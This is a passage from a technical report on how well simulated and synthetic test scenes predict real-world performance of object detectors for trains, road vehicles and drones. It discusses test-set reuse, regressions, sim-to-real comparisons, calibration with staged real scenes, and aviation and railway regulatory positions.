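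Test scenes can become less reliable even if the detector never trains on them. Each time engineers use a test result to choose the next training images or to pick the best of several detectors, they fit the detector slightly more closely to that test. If five versions of a detector are equally good but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. *RailSyn* runs this risk by choosing among five amounts of data. *DriveDreamer-RSI* picks weak scenes from its validation set, so it runs the same risk if that set is also used for the final score.

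Engineers should use one set of scenes to find failures and choose new data, and another to measure the result. They should look at the second set as rarely as possible. If they study its failures and use them for training, they have to build a new one. This is fairly easy in a simulator, provided they can get new locations and 3D models.

An independent tester can more easily keep the two apart. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, generate images only to fill gaps in a test set, for example by turning day into night, and never retrain the detector under test. Their expanded test sets showed a clearer difference between detectors that had been trained on night images and those that had not. This advantage is lost once the developers train on the same images.

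### Checking that nothing else got worse

Retraining a detector to work better in fog can make it worse in clear air, because the network uses the same internal settings in all conditions. Engineers call this a regression. The lower score for people in the Data Factory test is an example, and the group would have missed it if they had tested only for trains.

In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues' detector had trouble with cars that partly hid one another, so they replaced 250 of its 5,000 training images with such scenes. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent. The repetition was necessary because this precision varied by several points between runs. They also checked for regressions on the original kind of scene, where precision and recall both stayed within 0.2 points of their earlier values.

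A retrained detector can get worse at some scenes even if its average performance stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 20 people in the same 1,000 clear scenes, but the old version found 12 of the people the new one misses. If most of those 12 are lying down, the retraining may have created a new failure point. Engineers should run both versions on identical scenes, list the scenes that only the old version passed, and look for what they have in common. They then have to confirm any suspected weakness on new scenes.

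## Whether failures in virtual scenes predict failures in real operation

A detector that misses people in virtual fog at dusk may also miss them in the same real conditions, depending on the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between the simulation and reality. How small the gap has to be depends on what engineers want to conclude from the test.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

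The weakest claim about a virtual test's predictive value is that it ranks conditions in the same order as real operation, even if the scores differ. For example, a detector that does worse at night than in rain in the simulator would also do so outdoors. A correct ranking is enough to decide which conditions to film or train on next. To check the ranking, engineers need labelled real images from several conditions. With few conditions, the rankings can match by chance. Three conditions have six possible orders, so a random ranking would be right one time in six.

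A stronger claim is that the virtual test gives the same performance figures as real operation, for example a miss rate of 15 per cent in both. A simulator that raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points in every condition still ranks the conditions correctly, but its figures are wrong. To check the figures, engineers need real images that match the virtual ones in content, labels made by the same rules, and a tolerance for the difference that they set before they look at the results.

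The strongest claim is that the virtual test gives the real failure rate. For this, engineers also have to know how often each condition occurs in operation:

overall miss rate = sum over all conditions of (share of encounters × miss rate)

The shares have to come from sources outside the simulator, such as weather records and incident reports. The sum leaves out any conditions that nobody listed.

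### The same detectors on real and simulated roads

In 2024, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO directly compared real and simulated test images in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. Their interest was military, but they used road traffic because matching pairs of real and virtual images already existed. They ran a small and a large version of YOLOv8, both trained on everyday photographs, and computed the AP for cars, trucks and buses. They counted a detection as correct at an IoU of only 0.25 because finding the vehicle mattered more to them than outlining it exactly.

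The first comparison used KITTI, a collection of drives around Karlsruhe, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates five of these drives frame by frame in the Unity game engine.

| Scene | Small detector, real | Small detector, simulated | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| City road with busy junction | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
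| Junction, camera mostly still | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Motorway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

For both detectors, the forest road is the easiest scene and the city road the hardest, in reality and in simulation. Of the ten pairs of scenes, the simulation ranks eight in the same order as reality. A random ranking would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time, so this is only modest support for the ranking claim. The AP values agree less well. The large detector's simulated and real AP differ by 0.05 or less in four scenes, but the small detector's differ by up to 0.15.

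Part of the difference comes from the labels. On the city street, people labelled 2,898 vehicles in the real images, while the game engine labelled 5,327 in the virtual ones, including cars so well hidden that a person can hardly see them. The large detector therefore missed 12 per cent of the labelled vehicles in the real images and 32 per cent in the virtual ones. It raised 3,028 apparent false alarms in the real images and 913 in the virtual ones, partly because it found real cars that the annotators had missed.

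A detector can also score about the same on real and virtual images while making different errors. On the forest road, the AP was almost the same for both, and each version had 1,413 labelled vehicles. But the large detector raised 1,022 false alarms in the real images and only 267 in the virtual ones, which lacked many of the objects along the real road.

Fokkinga and colleagues used significance tests to compare the scores. For the large detector on the city road, the average AP was 0.50 in both versions, yet the difference across paired frames was statistically significant. With hundreds of images, even a tiny difference can be significant. A tester needs to know whether the difference is small enough to accept, and can check whether its whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies within a tolerance, such as 0.05. The calculation should also allow for the similarity between neighbouring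 video frames, which makes the real uncertainty larger than it seems.

### Dry nights and rainy nights

For the second comparison, the group built its own simulation of a road junction in Eindhoven, using public aerial images and building models. It had four 15-minute videos from one camera and labelled 60 frames from each by hand. For each video, it then generated 1,000 virtual images with similar light and weather, placing vehicles at random along the lanes. These are the results for the large detector:

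| Condition | AP, real | AP, simulated | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 | 18% | 20% |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 16% | 20% |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 | 22% | 37% |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 35% | 33% |

The miss rates for rainy nights were almost identical in the real images and the simulation, but apparently for different reasons. In the real images, darkness alone hardly mattered, but the detector did much worse on the rainy night. In the simulation, darkness alone caused the drop in performance, and rain made no further difference. The small detector showed the same pattern. A tester with only the simulation would have reported dry nights as a failure point and concluded that rain was harmless.

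The real night figures each come from about 200 vehicles, filmed on one dry night and one rainy night. If the vehicles were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the dry night would run from 16 to 28 per cent, which still excludes the simulated 37 per cent. But traffic may have differed between the two nights, so one rainy night can't establish how much rain matters in general. Trucks also distort the AP. The simulation contained one truck for every eight cars, a higher proportion than in the real videos, and the detectors often missed the virtual trucks or mistook them for cars. Counting only cars brought the simulated and real scores closer together, though most still differed significantly.

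The errors also affect the overall miss rate. If 60 per cent of vehicles appear on dry days, 10 per cent on rainy days, 25 per cent on dry nights and 5 per cent on rainy nights, the overall rate is about 20 per cent using the real miss rates and 25 per cent using the simulated ones. That may be close enough for a rough estimate, but engineers who relied on the simulated rates to choose which condition to fix would choose the wrong one.

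Fokkinga and colleagues give no figures for the effort involved in simulation. Building the junction and generating the images took relatively little effort, and in daylight the results for cars were comparable with those from the real videos. Rain, darkness, reflections and sensor noise need further tuning, which can add a lot of effort without a matching gain in accuracy. Yet difficult light and weather are among the main reasons for using a simulator. The group adjusted the wet ground until its reflections resembled those in the videos, and the images looked realistic to people, but the detectors still reacted differently than they did to the real videos.

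Other road data support the same conclusion. Fokkinga and colleagues describe an earlier comparison between SHIFT, a large set of synthetic images, and BDD100K, a set of real ones. Detection scores fell in similar ways in both sets as conditions changed, but detectors did best under an overcast sky in the real images and in clear weather in the synthetic ones.

The group suggests using simulation to find difficult conditions quickly and then filming those conditions in the real world, which is sensible even if the simulator is imperfect. A team that saw the low scores for virtual nights and then filmed several real nights would have had a good chance of discovering the problem with rain.

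### Checking a simulator without labelled photographs

Labelling photographs is expensive, so Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to check a simulator without labels. They measured how the detector's confidence changed with the position of a box's lower edge in the image, which indicates how far away the vehicle is. They fitted one curve to the real detections and another to the simulated ones, then tested whether the curves differed.

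The results did not match the differences in AP. The small detector's curves for the crowded city street did not differ significantly, although that scene had the largest difference in AP. The large detector's curves for the forest road did differ, although the AP scores were nearly equal. The group concludes that nobody has yet found a way to validate a simulation without real data. Until someone does, supporting a claim about real performance requires at least some labelled photographs.

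### Which differences make up the gap

In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review research on detectors that must work in unfamiliar conditions and distinguish three roles of synthetic images. As an "enabler", the images add variety to the training data. As a "probe", they let a tester change one condition at a time and look for failures. The "gap" is the performance a detector trained on synthetic images loses on real ones. They note that researchers have explored synthetic images far less as a probe than for training.

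Most of the evidence on the gap between virtual and real images comes from detectors trained on virtual images and tested on photographs. A virtual test usually takes a detector trained on photographs and runs it on virtual images, and a difference that matters in one direction may be harmless in the other. For example, a detector trained on clean renders may fail on noisy photographs, while one trained on noisy photographs may still work on clean renders.

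The largest set of experiments comes from a doctoral thesis at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, Rüter (2026) trained more than 1,700 variants of neural networks on images from game engines and tested them on real ones. The tasks included finding the basket at the end of a refuelling hose between two aircraft and labelling landscapes from a low-flying drone. The networks differed clearly in how well they transferred to real images, and much depended on the backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. Randomly changing the training images, especially their colours, also helped significantly, which suggests that colour is an important part of the difference between synthetic and real images.

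If the gap depends on the network, engineers have to measure it again when they switch to a new one. The TNO results support this dependence. When the group compared average scores at the junction with the still camera, it found a significant difference for the small detector but not for the large one. Colours are easy to check. Engineers can photograph a colour chart with the real camera, render the same chart in the same light and adjust the virtual camera until the two images match.

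Fine detail is another possible source of the gap between virtual and real scenes. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work showing that synthetic images vary less than photographs in their finest patterns, probably because synthetic textures are simpler. This could make the virtual test too easy when a person on a railway track is only 12 pixels tall, since a small figure is easier to pick out against smooth gravel than against real ballast. Where a generative model has added the detail, its errors become part of the gap.

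### Realistic images or the right content

A simulator can also be wrong about what is in the scene. In the road scenes that Talwar and colleagues built from German and American maps, a mismatch in features such as lane width hurt detectors more than a lack of realism did. Location also mattered in the SkyScenes drone images, where a model trained in towns did much worse in the countryside. Hofmeijer and colleagues report several studies in which more variety in the synthetic training images helped more than greater realism.

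The DLR study of landing sites shows what "the right content" can mean. Rüter and colleagues tested a detector trained only on photographs taken below 70 metres. Its AP50 was 0.56 on other photographs from those heights and 0.27 on photographs from above 70 metres. They tried to close this gap with three classes of synthetic image that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes. For class 1, which consists of real photographs with simple changes, they shrank the low photographs so that people looked as small as from higher up, and often joined several into one image. For class 2, they pasted cut-out people onto other aerial photographs. For class 3, they used images from a game engine.

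The researchers first added each class to the real training photographs. Then they trained detectors on synthetic images alone and tested them on 60 image sections from Heridal, a collection of aerial photographs of other landscapes.

| Synthetic images | AP50 above 70 m, added to real photographs | AP50 on Heridal, synthetic images alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs only) | 0.27 | 0.05 |
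| Class 1, shrunk photographs | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Class 2, pasted people | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Class 3, game engine | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.26 |

The shrunk photographs were by far the most useful of the three for the original site but the least useful elsewhere. Rüter and colleagues point out that the real photographs all show much the same grassy park, so the detector may have learned where in that park people tend to be. The images with more varied surroundings worked better in new landscapes, even though the pasted people had hard edges and no shadows.

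The study is about training, but its photographs and detector could also be used to check a synthetic test. An engineer could run the original detector on the shrunk photographs and see whether its AP50 falls to about 0.27, as it does on real photographs from that height. If it does, shrinking photographs is an easy way to predict the effect of altitude, at least over this park.

It makes sense to get the content of a virtual scene right before improving its realism. If the virtual line has the wrong track layout or the wrong kind of signals, the test does not represent the real line, and better rendering will not fix that. Engineers can check the layout against a map. Realism matters most when the test is about light or weather. At the junction in Eindhoven, the simulated night was misleading even though the layout was right.

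### Calibrating with a small real set

A team can check how far to trust a virtual test by staging a modest number of real scenes. They put a mannequin on a closed test track, record its distance, posture and clothing, measure the light and visibility, and film it with the train's camera. They then rebuild each scene in the simulator with the same values and run the same detector on both versions. Filming some scenes twice shows how often the detector's results differ between real takes. If they differ in 5 per cent of cases, no simulator can be expected to agree with reality in much more than 95 per cent.

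In the following invented example, the team has staged 200 scenes with one mannequin each.

| | Found in virtual scene | Missed in virtual scene |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real scene | 176 | 4 |
| Missed in real scene | 8 | 12 |

Of the 16 virtual misses, 12 were also real misses, so a virtual miss correctly predicted a real one 75% of the time. But the virtual test revealed only 12 of the 20 real misses. The other 8 are more dangerous than the 4 virtual misses that were not real misses, because virtual testing alone would leave them undetected.

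The team can use the pairs to correct a much larger virtual test. Suppose the detector misses the person in 7 per cent of 100,000 further virtual scenes. In the staged scenes, the real miss rate was 10 per cent and the virtual one 8 per cent, so the team adds the difference:

estimated real miss rate = 7% + (10% − 8%) = 9%

The 95 per cent interval extends about 3.4 percentage points to either side. It would extend 4.2 points with the 200 real scenes alone, so adding the virtual scenes narrows it about as much as staging 100 more real ones would. The benefit shrinks as the real and virtual versions of a scene disagree more often. They disagreed in 12 of the 200 scenes here. If they had disagreed in about 18, the team could have estimated the rate just as well without the simulator.

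This calculation only works if the staged scenes and the large virtual test are random samples of the same conditions, and it only gives the failure rate in operation if those conditions are as common in the sample as they are in operation. A team that stages its most interesting failures instead learns how many of its suspected failure points are real. Suppose a search finds 40 suspected failure points, and the team stages 10 of them at random and confirms 6. Its best guess is that 24 of the 40 are real, but with only 10 checked, the number could be anywhere from about 10 to 35. Until it stages more, the team should treat the remaining 30 as suspicions and expect about 18 of them to be real.

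How much to discount a virtual failure is least certain when the scene is too dangerous to stage. Liang and colleagues, for instance, confirmed several kinds of landing failure with a real drone but did not attempt collisions with fixed objects. Confirming the harmless failures is weak evidence that the dangerous ones are real if the dangerous ones depend on parts of the simulator that the staged scenes never used, such as fast movement or dense fog.

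When the results on the two versions differ, the team should look for the cause and correct the simulator. As with a retrained detector, it must then test the corrected simulator on scenes that were not used for the correction. For example, it can tune the simulator on half the pairs and test it on the other half.

### What existing recordings allow

Some comparisons between virtual and real scenes are possible today without staging new scenes. The railway dataset RailGoerl24 already contains staged scenes of people and bicycles in danger. A team could rebuild its one site in a simulator, put virtual people in the same positions and compare the results scene by scene. OSDaR23 would allow similar comparisons along several real lines, although only three of its sequences show a long stretch of movement.

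RAIL-BENCH can help check how a simulator handles small and hidden objects. The best detector's mean AP is about 23 per cent lower at the moderate level than at the easy level, and about 47 per cent lower at the hard level. If the same detector's score falls much less on virtual objects with the same range of sizes and occlusion, the virtual scenes are probably too clean.

Drone data are better suited to such checks because some collections include flight details. PeopleOnGrass gives the altitude and angle of each photograph. Archangel also has matching synthetic images, so testers can use it to check whether heights, angles and postures rank in the same order of difficulty in the real and synthetic sets. Panev and colleagues measured the gains from retraining on generated images, so their results do not show whether the rankings match.

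Real recordings from one site can also be a poor guide to how a detector will perform on another line. In the Data Factory experiments, most of a detector's large gain on held-out scenes from RailGoerl24 disappeared on newer recordings from elsewhere. A virtual copy of the line where a detector will run might therefore predict its performance there better than real images from a different line. None of the work described here reports that comparison for obstacle detection on trains, though it would be among the most useful to have.

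### What aviation regulators accept

EASA has consistently treated synthetic tests as a supplement to real ones. Laux and colleagues summarise its early position: synthetic tests do not replace real tests, and developers should never use synthetic data without analysing how they differ from real data, however realistic the synthetic data look. EASA also acknowledged that synthetic data help to find cases that almost never occur or would be very costly to reproduce.

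The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, states that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the conditions in which the aircraft can fly. The paper makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a slower and more accurate computer model and may be tested entirely on data from that model. The exception does not cover object detectors, because they have to work in the real world.

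The same paper asks developers to test a network in difficult conditions such as snow and fog, and with inputs from outside its ODD. Virtual scenes are an obvious source of such tests. It also asks for a bound on how much worse the network could do in operation than in development. One classical bound on this difference is

difference < √((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N)

where N is the number of training images, δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong, and d measures how complex a set of patterns the network can fit. With a million images and a d of a million, the bound is 0.83, so the error rate could be 83 percentage points higher in operation. EASA itself notes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. A separate test set gives a much tighter one. With 3,000 independent test images, the measured error rate is within about 2.5 points of the true one with 95 per cent confidence.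 But this holds only for images like those in the test set. Three million virtual images would pin down the error rate in the virtual world very precisely and leave the sim-to-real gap as it was.

The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply them to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent, as with a drone that chooses its own landing site.

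EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in a September paper that an AI-based tool should be qualified to a level that fits the risk if an approved organisation relies on its output in safety-related work without fully and independently checking it. A generative model that makes test images look real is arguably such a tool, so a developer would have to either qualify the model or check its images, including whether every labelled person is still there.

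### What railway standards require

European railway standards such as EN 50126 and EN 50129 require developers to document why a system is safe enough, but they were developed around equipment whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. The partners in AutomatedTrain did not plan to use machine learning for any safety-relevant function under the current standards, so the project set no precedent for accepting virtual tests of a neural network.

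The Office of Rail and Road expects a technical system to be at least as safe as the staff it replaces, so developers could use real data to compare detectors with drivers. Drivers in the OSDaR23 work detected a person at a median distance of 240 metres. A developer could stage the same task for the detector, measure its detection distance in clear weather and a few other conditions, and use calibrated virtual scenes for the conditions in between.

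Such a comparison gives an estimate with an uncertainty of 3 percentage points, which is far too imprecise to verify the safety target that Gleirscher and colleagues assume, at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. They also propose combining detection channels, and virtual scenes can help test whether these channels fail independently, but this result also depends on the simulator. If the simulated fog affects only the camera, a camera and a laser scanner will appear more independent than they are, so the team has to repeat at least part of the test in real fog.
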